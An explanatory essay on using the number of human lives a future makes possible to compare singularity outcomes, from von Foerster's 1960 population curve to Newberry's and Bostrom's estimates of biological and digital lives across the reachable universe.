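# The number of human lives made possible as a measure of singularity outcomes

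## What is counted, and where the idea comes from

A technological singularity is a rapid technological transition that radically changes human affairs. Most people who use the term expect machines more capable than humans to bring it about. Afterwards, humanity might stay at roughly its present size with better tools, spread through the solar system in enormous numbers, live for a thousand years each, or die out. Judging whether one of these futures is better than another, or worth some risk to reach, requires a way to compare them.

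One simple way to measure singularity outcomes is to count the human lives that each future makes possible, or "lives enabled" for short. A future in which a hundred trillion people live scores a hundred trillion, and a future in which humanity dies out next year scores almost nothing. Using this count to judge which future is better requires a further premise, such as the total view in population ethics, on which one outcome is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. A physicist or a demographer can try to estimate the count before anyone has agreed about the ethics.

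### People alive, lives and life-years

Discussions of "how many people" a future holds tend to confuse three quantities. These are the number of people alive at one time, which a census records, the number of lives over all time, and the number of life-years, where one life-year is one year lived by one person. If a village always has 100 people, lasts for 1,000 years, and everyone in it lives to 50, it has 2,000 lives and 100,000 life-years over its whole history.

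A short identity connects them:

N = P × T / L

The number of lives is N = P × T / L, where P is the population at one time, T the duration and L the average lifespan. P × T gives the total life-years, and each life accounts for an average of L of them. Equivalently, a steady population has to replace P / L people every year for T years. The formula is exact only for a steady population. If the population changes, the area under the population curve replaces P × T. People already alive at the start add at most P lives, which is about 0.01 per cent of the total for ten billion people with 100-year lives over a million years.

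Because the formula divides by L, longer lives lower the count. If the population stays at ten billion and everyone lives ten times as long, the number of life-years stays the same but the number of lives falls to a tenth. A carrying capacity, the largest population that a place can sustain at one time, supplies only P. Someone who quotes a carrying capacity as a number of lives has left out the factor T / L, which is ten thousand in the example just given.

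Four invented futures serve as test cases. The numbers in brackets are welfare per life-year, where welfare means how well a life goes for whoever lives it. Zero means a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and 1 is the welfare level in the first future.

| Future | People alive at one time | Lifespan | Duration | Life-years (welfare per life-year) | Lives enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
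| Continuation | 10 billion | 100 years | 1 million years | 10¹⁶ (1) | 10¹⁴ |
| Longevity | 10 billion | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 10¹⁶ (5) | 10¹³ |
| Settlement | 10 trillion | 100 years | 1 million years | 10¹⁹ (0.001) | 10¹⁷ |
| Replacement | no humans, only machine minds | – | – | 0 human life-years (unspecified) | 0 |

Settlement enables the most lives, by a factor of a thousand, followed by Continuation, Longevity and Replacement. The bracketed numbers don't affect this order. Settlement would still rank first if its people were miserable, and Replacement would score zero, the same as an empty planet, whether its machine minds flourished or felt nothing.

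### Why anyone would count lives

The measure is attractive partly because it leaves out welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, getting what one wants or something else, and nobody has a unit for it, whereas governments already count births and deaths. In *A critical look at catastrophe risk assessments* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent defended counting lives on roughly these grounds. He argued that risk policy measures losses in human lives because people share that value more widely, and hold it more strongly, than most others. He granted that the measure cannot represent everything people care about.

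The ranking also tolerates large errors in the estimates. Settlement makes possible roughly a thousand times as many lives as Continuation, so a population estimate that was off by a factor of two or five would not change their order. Estimates of the far future are rarely accurate to within a factor of five, and a measure that needed more precision than that would be useless. This tolerance applies only to errors in the inputs and does not address doubts about whether the right thing is being counted.

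A more historical argument is that earlier transitions of comparable importance were visible in population. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world product, the market value of everything people produce, as a sequence of three modes of steady exponential growth. In the May 2000 version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which began to dominate around 4856 BC. Under industry, the underlying doubling time is 6.3 years. The actual economy of the time doubled about every 15 years, and Hanson attributed the difference to a slow transition in which industry would not overtake the older mode until 2020.

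Hanson (2000) wrote in the abstract of the December version that each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern held once more, a new mode might appear within the next century with a doubling time of days. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and the May figures support that caution. The three-mode model gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. A rival model, which added four exponentials together and fitted the data almost as well, gave a range from about 18 days to 4 years.

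The source of the early output figures matters more for the measure of lives enabled. Nobody recorded world product before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long reconstructed the earlier figures from population estimates, using a simple relation between population growth and consumption per person. Hanson then expressed the series as an equivalent number of humans living at subsistence income. For most of its length, the output curve is therefore very nearly a population curve in other units. It cannot serve as independent evidence that population keeps pace with output, because De Long assumed that connection to construct it.

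The evidence for the oldest period is even weaker. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for the time before 10,000 BC with two estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BC, which he entered at 750,000 BC. The first estimate came from geneticists who said only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period, so a doubling time of 224,000 years sounds much more certain than the evidence warrants.

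The population record itself still shows growth speeding up sharply with farming. As Hanson notes, for most of history new productive abilities mainly fed more people at about the same near-subsistence level, so a better way of getting food led to a larger population. Industry broke that connection. In the last century or so, wealth has grown faster than population, so a population count captures only part of what changed. Given that record, it would not be surprising if a further transition had little visible effect on population.

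### The population curve that reached infinity

In November 1960, before that break was visible, the Austrian American physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, extended the link between people and technology to its limit. They published a paper in *Science* predicting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Gibbs (2026) retold the story that day in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

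Their reasoning started from communication. Animals that cannot cooperate compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can form coalitions, and von Foerster's group supposed that a larger population would therefore be better at overcoming its environment and would grow faster per head. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population, which makes the yearly increase proportional to the population squared:

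dN/dt = a × N², with the solution N = K / (t₀ − t)

N is the number of people alive at time t, and a, K and t₀ are constants. The curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling takes half the time that remains before t₀, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, whereas an exponential curve doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. Mathematicians call t₀, the point where N becomes infinite, a singularity. The researchers let the power of (t₀ − t) vary, fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, and got a power of 0.99, a K of 179 billion and a t₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.

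The decimal falls in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke and that the margin of error was too wide to support it.

With a margin that wide, the passing of the date proves little by itself, but the population figures show that the curve no longer fits. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, taken from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition of the official United Nations estimates and projections. The fitted curve gives about 480 billion for the same day. Even with t₀ at the late end of its margin and the other constants unchanged, the curve gives about 31 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), global population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, and the real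 population fell behind the curve around 1993.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, and hunger had little to do with it. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now. In an announcement reproduced in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), the UN projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier.

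Some researchers still find the hyperbola useful for describing the past. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found roughly exponential growth at first, then hyperbolic growth that began around 1700 and points to a singularity in 2030. Hanson had earlier fitted a hyperbola to world product, which became infinite in 2004, but the average error was 10 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for his three modes. The dates depend on the data and period chosen, and the slowdown in growth since the 1960s is a reason not to read any of them as a forecast.

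The 1960 curve also shows how counting people differs from counting life-years. The area under the curve, which represents life-years, is finite because its power, 0.99, is less than 1. An infinite number of people would come into existence by doomsday, but from 1958 onwards they would share only about 19 trillion life-years, because nearly all of the later arrivals would have had no time to live.

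The forecast's error is more relevant to the singularity. Von Foerster's group expected the population to grow to fill whatever room technology made for it, but it did not. Since then, researchers have had to separate the number of lives that resources could support, called possible lives, from forecasts of how many people will actually live.

### From deaths to future lives

An early calculation of the number of future lives came out of a dispute about the safety of a particle accelerator. In 1999 two groups of physicists examined whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, New York, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. There were good theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. The groups also used astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays, to set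 upper bounds on the risk. One of these bounds put the chance of catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten years of operation.

Kent objected that this bound, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Under British rules for nuclear waste, a one-in-a-million risk of killing about five people was already too high. Kent argued that the same standard, scaled up to the whole population, would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵.

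Then he added the people who would never be born. He supposed that humanity had a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth, about a billion years more, with ten billion people alive at a time, a quality of life no worse than in 2000 and lifespans of a hundred years:

10¹⁰ × 10⁻² × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ lives

This is P × T / L, with division by a hundred years written as 10⁻². The total is about ten million times the living population, and Kent lowered the risk he would accept by the same factor, to far below 10⁻²². Under the physicists' bound, the expected loss of future lives could be as high as two billion.

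Kent called the calculation crude and open to criticism, and one of his simplifications changes what he was counting. He ignored the possibility of longer lifespans because one 700-year life could arguably be equated with seven 100-year lives. In a revised text he explained this as adding up person-years. His 10¹⁷ "lives" are therefore 10¹⁹ life-years divided into hundred-year units. By that convention Longevity would tie with Continuation, though it is ten times lower when separate lives are counted. Kent also asked whether the loss of future generations is a loss to the people who never get to exist or to those alive now, who lose their successors. He thought it was a loss to both, but conceded that either answer raises difficulties.

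He left migration to other planets out of the calculation, although he noted that it could vastly increase the population and let humanity outlast the Earth. Three years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom included it, multiplying by the number of stars within reach to estimate how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay in settling them. By then, writers had used the same kind of calculation to estimate both the lives that would be lost to a catastrophe and those lost to delay.

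Numbers of this kind have since appeared outside philosophy. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023 that he would love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system, partly because so many people would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any given time. His figure is for people alive at once and includes no duration. If each person lived 100 years, a population of a trillion would have to last 10,000 years to match the 10¹⁴ lives of Continuation. If their civilisation collapsed after 1,000 years, it would have held ten trillion lives, a tenth of Continuation's total, despite having a hundred times as many people alive at once.

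## How many lives the Earth, the solar system and the reachable universe could hold

Bezos's trillion people would need only a small fraction of the solar system's resources. To estimate how many people a place could support, one divides the resource that would run out first, such as farmland, sunlight or matter, by the amount each person needs. The formula P × T / L then converts that population into a number of possible lives. Newberry (2021) ran this calculation in *How many lives does the future hold?* for the Earth, the solar system, the Milky Way and the part of the universe humans could ever reach, first for biological people and then for digital ones.

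He counted lives per century and assumed that each life lasts 100 years, so a steady population of 11 billion produces 11 billion lives a century and the formula needs no term for lifespan. Lives of 80 years would raise each total by a quarter, which is negligible when the totals range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁵⁴.

### The Earth

For the Earth, Newberry took the population from the United Nations, which in 2019 projected about 11 billion people for 2100, and supposed that it would stay at that level for a million years, or 10,000 centuries:

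11 billion lives a century × 10,000 centuries = 1.1 × 10¹⁴ lives

That is about a thousand times the 100 billion or so people who have lived so far.

He called 11 billion a conservative lower bound, but the published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity only partly support him. He reports that they go as low as two billion, though almost all are above four billion. Some reach hundreds of billions or even trillions because they assume technology that would let far more people live on the planet. If the limit is two or four billion, a population of 11 billion would probably run out of some essential resource long before the million years are up. Low birth rates could also keep the population well under any of these limits. The UN's 2024 projection has the population starting to fall before 2100.

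The million years comes from the record of natural extinctions. Newberry drew on a 2019 paper in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of our species, roughly 200,000 years, to estimate the risk of natural extinction. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is about 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower, and humanity could expect to last at least another 87,000 years. Other records suggest a longer future. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, species in the human lineage have averaged about 970,000, and mass extinctions come every 30 to 100 million years. Depending on which record he used, Newberry's total for the Earth ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ lives.

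These records leave out man-made dangers and possible defences against asteroids and volcanoes. Newberry argued that the two omissions do not cancel, because a man-made catastrophe could take away at most the million years, whereas good defences could add hundreds of millions, perhaps up to the end of the biosphere in about a billion years. Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ lives assumed a billion years with nearly the same population, and the longer duration accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates. Two billion people for 87,000 years would make about 2 × 10¹² lives, and a trillion people for a billion years would make 10¹⁹.

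### The solar system

Beyond the Earth, Newberry treated energy as the limit on population. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts. If each Earth's worth of sunlight supported 11 billion people, the solar system could hold about 2 × 10¹⁹ people at once, about twenty million times Bezos's trillion. Planets don't have nearly enough surface for that many people, so most would live in artificial habitats such as O'Neill cylinders, large hollow structures that rotate to substitute for gravity. Newberry noted that building in free space takes less energy than building on a planet.

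This calculation allows each person a generous amount of energy. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, or about 15 megawatts for each of 11 billion people, and a human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops turned 1 per cent of sunlight into food, 10 kilowatts would feed a person, and the Sun could feed about 4 × 10²² people. Matter would then run short before energy did. Taking the Earth apart would yield about 270 tonnes for each person in Newberry's estimate for the solar system, which might make a habitat, but only about 160 kilograms each for 4 × 10²² people. His estimate therefore looks low, though by a factor of a couple of thousand at most.

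For the duration he took a million years as the minimum and the Sun's remaining five billion years of steady burning as the maximum. Treating every duration in between as equally likely, he got an average of about 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries:

2.2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century × 2.5 × 10⁷ centuries = 5.5 × 10²⁶ lives

Newberry rounded this to 10²⁷. Using an average duration makes the figure partly a forecast, since a count of strictly possible lives would use the full five billion years and be twice as large. The average also depends on the probability assigned to each duration. If each tenfold range of durations were equally likely, the average would drop to about 600 million years. Either change would alter the total by less than a factor of ten.

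### Other stars and other galaxies

The Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars. Newberry multiplied the solar system's population by the lower number, which should give:

2 × 10¹⁹ people per star × 10¹¹ stars = 2 × 10³⁰ people

He wrote 10²⁵ instead, which is too low by a factor of 200,000.

His upper limit for the duration was the end of star formation, about ten trillion years from now. The average duration is then five trillion years, which he halved to allow for the possibility that the vacuum of space is unstable and will one day collapse. Over 2.5 trillion years, the correct population would produce about 5 × 10⁴⁰ lives.

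Newberry also assumed, in effect, that 100 billion stars would shine as brightly as the Sun for 2.5 trillion years, but a star like the Sun lasts only about ten billion. Small red stars burn for trillions of years but are much dimmer. Newberry acknowledged that stars differ, and cited an estimate that they will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. For a star of the Sun's mass, 0.1 per cent is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough for some 15 billion years at the Sun's present output. On starlight alone, his method therefore overstates the lives in the Milky Way and beyond by a factor of about 170. A civilisation might make up the shortfall from other sources of energy, such as feeding matter into black holes, as Newberry suggested, but it would have to turn about a sixth of the stars' mass into usable energy.

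Beyond the Milky Way, the expansion of space limits how much anyone can reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, but the space between such groups is stretching at an accelerating rate. A light signal sent today will therefore never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Astronomers can in principle observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the reachable region is (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent, of the observable one, and the share is shrinking. In about 150 billion years, no signal will be able to pass between our group of galaxies and its nearest neighbour.

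Ord took these distances from the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy accelerates the universe's expansion. He cautioned that some evidence casts doubt on the model and that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion did not keep accelerating.

Estimates of the number of stars inside this boundary agree fairly well. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass. Newberry's source gave 20 billion reachable galaxies, which contain the same number of stars if each has 100 billion. Spacecraft would reach fewer stars because they travel more slowly than light. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. In Bostrom's earlier work, the low end is for probes travelling at half the speed of light and the high end is for probes at 99 per cent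 of it.

Launching the probes may take few resources compared with the expansion that follows. According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, earlier work had shown that a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy and then settle all the stars there. The paper also cites Hanson's argument that competition would push settlers to spend a growing share of what they found on further expansion. If he is right, much of the universe's resources would go into travel instead of supporting lives. Bostrom and colleagues expected the technology for such probes to mature within some years of the arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans. They also assumed that no other civilisation has reached these stars first.

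Newberry supposed that humanity might settle between 80 or so galaxies, those of its local group, and all 20 billion reachable galaxies. The midpoint is ten billion, but he gave four billion. Four billion galaxies like the Milky Way would hold 8 × 10³⁹ people at any one time, and about 2 × 10⁵⁰ lives over 2.5 trillion years.

### Digital people in Newberry's estimate

If digital persons count as lives, the totals are much higher, because a computer running a mind would need no farmland and far less than 15 megawatts of sunlight. Newberry supposed that computers could support a conscious mind on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, and that 1 per cent of the available sunlight would power them. One per cent of the Earth's 170,000 terawatts is 1,700 terawatts, enough for about 85 trillion minds at once. The same method gives 2 × 10²³ minds for the solar system, and multiplying by the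 number of stars and galaxies gives the larger totals.

The recalculated totals below use four billion galaxies and 20 watts throughout. They leave out the fuel correction, which would divide the totals for the Milky Way and the reachable universe by about 170.

| Place settled | People at one time | Duration | Lives, recalculated | Lives in Newberry's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
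| Solar system | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 billion years | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 trillion years | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ |
| Reachable universe | 8 × 10³⁹ | 2.5 trillion years | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Earth, digital | 9 × 10¹³ | 1 million years | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system, digital | 2 × 10²³ | 2.5 billion years | 5 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, digital | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2.5 trillion years | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
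| Reachable universe, digital | 8 × 10⁴³ | 2.5 trillion years | 2 × 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry called his report a working draft that probably contained errors, and most of those it contains make little difference at this precision. In the text he multiplied the reachable universe's population by 50 trillion years, although he had said the duration was the same as the Milky Way's, which was 2.5 trillion. As a result, the text gives 10⁴⁶ lives and the table gives 10⁴⁵. He used four billion galaxies for biological people and eight billion for digital ones. He described a brain as using 20 watts but divided by 12, which raised the Earth's digital population from 85 trillion to 140 trillion. He also gave the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface as 1,730 terawatts, when that is only 1 per cent of it, though his calculation used the right number.

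The 10²⁵ figure, however, makes the biological totals for the Milky Way and the reachable universe about 100,000 times too small. Newberry's own table shows a sign of the mistake: switching from biological to digital people multiplies the solar system's capacity by about 10⁴ and the Milky Way's by 10⁹, although a digital mind would need no less power in another star system. The error also changes one comparison. In Newberry's table, biological people across the reachable universe tie with digital people in the Milky Way at 10⁴⁵ lives, but after recalculation the biological people lead by a factor of several hundred thousand.

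Nearly all of the digital advantage in this table comes from the energy allotted to each person. A biological person gets roughly 15 megawatts of sunlight. A digital person effectively gets 2,000 watts, because each digital mind uses 20 watts and only 1 per cent of the supply goes to running minds. The ratio is about 8,000. Biological people living on 10 kilowatts of sunlight each would need only five times as much energy as digital people, though they would also need enough matter for their habitats.

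### Estimates from computing power

Another way to count digital people is to divide the computing power that a star could drive by the computing power that one mind needs. Bostrom did this in 2003 for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own. He assumed 10¹³ stars, 10⁴² operations a second from a planet-sized computing structure around each, and 10¹⁷ operations a second to run one human mind:

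10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If computers ran 10³⁸ minds at a time and each mind lived for a century, there would be 10³⁸ lives a century. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹. He also made a cautious estimate that doesn't rely on minds run on computers. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, or about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second.

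Both of the computing figures are old and rough. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives the 10⁴² as an estimate from 2000 for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and it has two estimates for the brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, published one in 1989. He estimated the computing needed to replicate the part of the retina that enhances contrast, whose function was already understood, and scaled that up to about 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by how often they fire, and got 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. If Moravec was right, the supercluster could run 10⁴¹ minds at once, a thousand times Bostrom's figure.

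Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a version of the calculation behind the higher estimate. It assumes that a brain has 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second, which comes to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A star that powers 10⁴² operations a second could therefore run 10²⁶ minds, though the entry gives 10²⁵, a tenth as many. The entry also warns that a mind could need more computation than this, because 100 operations a second may be too few to imitate a synapse faithfully, or less, because the brain may use its computing power inefficiently. Newberry similarly suggested that engineers could design digital people to waste less energy than a copied human brain.

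Arbital estimated that the reachable stars could support 10⁵⁴ quality-adjusted life-years, assuming there are 4 × 10²⁰ of them and each lasts a billion years. The calculation counts each year of existence as at most one quality-adjusted life-year. The total is equivalent to about 10⁵² hundred-year lives.

Bostrom wanted his 2003 figures to replace an even larger one, which Ćirković had derived from thermodynamics in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. Processing a bit of information irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which is smaller at lower temperatures. The energy of starlight therefore limits how much information a civilisation could process. Ćirković assumed a supercluster as luminous as 10¹² Suns and computers running close to 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. At 10 per cent efficiency, a century of this light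 would be enough to process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He divided by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the "complexity" of a human being, and concluded that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes.

Bostrom objected that no known technology could come remotely close to using all of that energy productively. Ćirković had allowed for some waste with his 10 per cent, but his divisor of 10²³ bits per lifetime is a more serious weakness. At Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second, and with at least one bit per operation, a mind would use 10²³ bits in a million seconds, so Ćirković's "lifetimes" would last about twelve days. A hundred years of thinking takes at least 3 × 10²⁶ bits, which reduces his total to about 2 × 10⁴³ lives a century. That is still 100,000 times Bostrom's 10³⁸, mainly because Ćirković's computers operate near the thermodynamic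 limit.

By 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was also assuming computers near that limit, though at ordinary temperatures, and he had extended the territory from one supercluster to all the stars that probes could reach. Bostrom and colleagues repeat the resulting totals, about 10³⁵ biological lives or at least 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The biological figure supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years:

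10²⁰ stars × 0.1 × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10³⁵ lives

The chapter summary *Superintelligence 8* bases its digital figure on a total of 10⁸⁵ operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated lives, so each life takes 10²⁷ operations. Counting operations per life is useful because the result doesn't depend on a mind's speed. A mind that runs ten times as fast has its hundred years of experience in ten years, using the same number of operations.

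The figure of 10⁸⁵ operations can be checked against physics. Spread over 10²⁰ stars, it comes to 10⁶⁵ operations for each. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts could power roughly 10⁴⁷ operations a second. At that rate, 10⁶⁵ operations would take 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, which is only about three times the lifetime of a star like the Sun. The most important assumption is the rate of 10⁴⁷ operations a second, which is 100,000 times the 2003 figure and which no one knows how to achieve.

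### Which assumptions change the total most

Newberry's recalculated total rises from 10¹⁴ biological lives for the Earth to 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the reachable universe. The larger population accounts for about 30 of those 36 factors of ten, and the longer duration accounts for the other six. No other assumption changes the total as much as whether people leave the Earth and how far they get.

The biggest difference between estimates that include other galaxies is the number of people per star. The table lists the number of people per average star in each estimate, and how much starlight each person would get if the star were as bright as the Sun.

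| Estimate | People per star | Starlight per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2014, biological | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ watts |
| Bostrom 2003, biological | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ watts |
| Newberry, biological | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁷ watts |
| Newberry, digital | 2 × 10²³ | 2,000 watts |
| Bostrom 2003, digital | 10²⁵ | 40 watts |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | 3 × 10²⁹ | about 0.001 watts |

The number of people per star grows by a factor of 3 × 10²¹ from top to bottom, while the estimates of reachable stars differ by a factor of about 2,000 and the durations, from a billion to 2.5 trillion years, by about 2,500. Even the two biological totals for the reachable universe differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Newberry's recalculated total of 2 × 10⁵⁰ exceeds Bostrom's 10³⁵ because Newberry assumes four times as many stars, 2,500 times the duration and 200 billion times as many people around each star. Bostrom assumed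 that people live on the surfaces of planets, which nearly all starlight misses, and he granted that O'Neill cylinders would add many powers of ten.

Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives and 10³⁵ biological lives therefore rest on different assumptions about energy, and their ratio of 10²³ doesn't show how much more efficiently digital people would use resources. The ratio compares computers near the limits of physics, which use the whole output of every star, with people who use almost none of it. Newberry calculated it and warned that the two figures were not meant to imply a general rule. When both kinds of people live on captured starlight, as in Newberry's own estimates, the ratio is about 8,000, and it could be as low as five if the biological people used little energy. Whether it could be much higher than 8,000 depends on how much energy each digital mind needs. The computers in Bostrom's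 2003 estimate would use about 40 watts per mind, close to what a brain uses, and those in his 2014 estimate about a thousandth of a watt.

Even a thousandth of a watt may not be the minimum, since the energy needed per bit falls with temperature and the universe is still cooling. Ćirković calculated that accelerating expansion stops the cooling at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A civilisation that saved its fuel until then could in principle get about 10³⁰ times as many operations from each joule as at today's 2.73 kelvin. Until then, it would have to keep the fuel from burning, as it is now doing in stars.

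## What counts as one human life

Every estimate of digital lives converts watts or computer operations into lives at a fixed rate, which requires defining one life. Newberry counted "human-life-equivalents", which he called "lives" for short. He avoided counting strictly human lives because evolution or some other transformation would plausibly make that unit irrelevant over long enough periods. The number of *Homo sapiens* would probably fall to zero early in his longest scenarios, even without a catastrophe.

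He assumed that his unit would stay morally meaningful throughout, and set aside the question of which kinds of descendants it would fit. This presupposes that a descendant's existence divides into separate lives, and that some known number of them equals one human life. For digital people, he counted 20 watts for a century, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules, as one life. If engineers built computers 1,000 times as efficient, they could use the saving to run 1,000 minds, or to run one mind 1,000 times as fast. Counting 20 watts per life would give one life in either case, and counting 0.02 watts would give 1,000, although 1,000 minds are very different from one fast mind.

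### Four hard cases

An emulation is a human brain scanned and run as software. The table gives counts for four invented cases over one calendar year. "Bodies" are the machines in use, "streams" are separate sequences of experience, and a "subjective year" is as much experience as a human has in a year. "Distinct lives" leaves out exact repeats.

| Case | Bodies | Streams | Subjective years | Distinct lives |
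|---|---|---|---|---|
| One emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| One emulation runs as a million exact copies | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 or 1 | 1,000,000 or 1 | 1 |
| One emulation becomes 1,000 differing copies each morning, and its owner deletes 999 each night | 1,000 | 1,000 at a time, about 365,000 in all | 1,000 | 1 or about 365,000 |
| One emulation runs across 1,000 machines | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

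An ordinary human scores 1 in every column, so demographers never had to choose between these methods. Counting bodies is the easiest method and the least useful for digital people. It scores the emulation spread over many machines at 1,000 and the fast emulation at 1, although the fast one has 1,000 times as much experience.

### Running faster

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a hundred years in about 37 days. The table counts it as one life because nobody stops it. If its owner replaced it with a different emulation after every hundred subjective years, the same computer would host 1,000 lives a century. The formula P × T / L gives this answer only if T and L are both measured in calendar time or both in subjective time. Dividing a calendar century by a lifespan of a hundred subjective years would give one life.

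The usual argument for counting subjective time is a thought experiment, which *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) presents but argues against. Tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system. After her death, people use the record to run conscious simulations of her life, one taking under an hour and another taking decades. Every simulation feels the same from the inside, so it seems that the pleasures and pains in each should count equally.

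Mogensen asked what the feeling of duration consists of. One theory is that time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. For example, a driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that a few seconds had lasted five minutes. But a pain is no worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster. Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make a longer experience. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames to count.

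There might also be unconscious gaps between the frames, so that a higher frame rate fills more of each second with pain. The amount of pain would then still depend on clock time. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps would multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. A mind could therefore suffer a million times as much per second as a human only if conscious frames filled no more than a millionth of human waking life. Mogensen concluded that no known account of subjective duration explains why it should matter for welfare, and he left open the possibility that clock time doesn't matter in itself either.

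His argument is about how good or bad an experience is, and it does not affect the number of lives. Every run of Simone's simulation contains the same childhood and friendships, so each is an equally complete life. The choice of clock does affect the number of life-years. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed live 1,000 subjective years for every calendar year, so anyone who multiplies life-years by welfare has to choose which kind to count.

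### Identical lives

Copying is probably the least resource-intensive way to add streams and subjective years. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether copying adds anything of value. He imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and terminally ill, but their brains are intact. Their lives can continue as emulations inside sealed computers that have no effect on the outside world. The emulations are conscious, their lives are good, and their simulated surroundings are rich enough that nobody is lonely. Each copy of Alice gets the same surroundings and the same random events, so the copies never diverge.

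The choice is between running Alice's life N times and running N different people's lives once each. Kent saw no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V. Repeating Alice's life takes fewer resources because it requires only one brain scan and engineers have only one program to improve.

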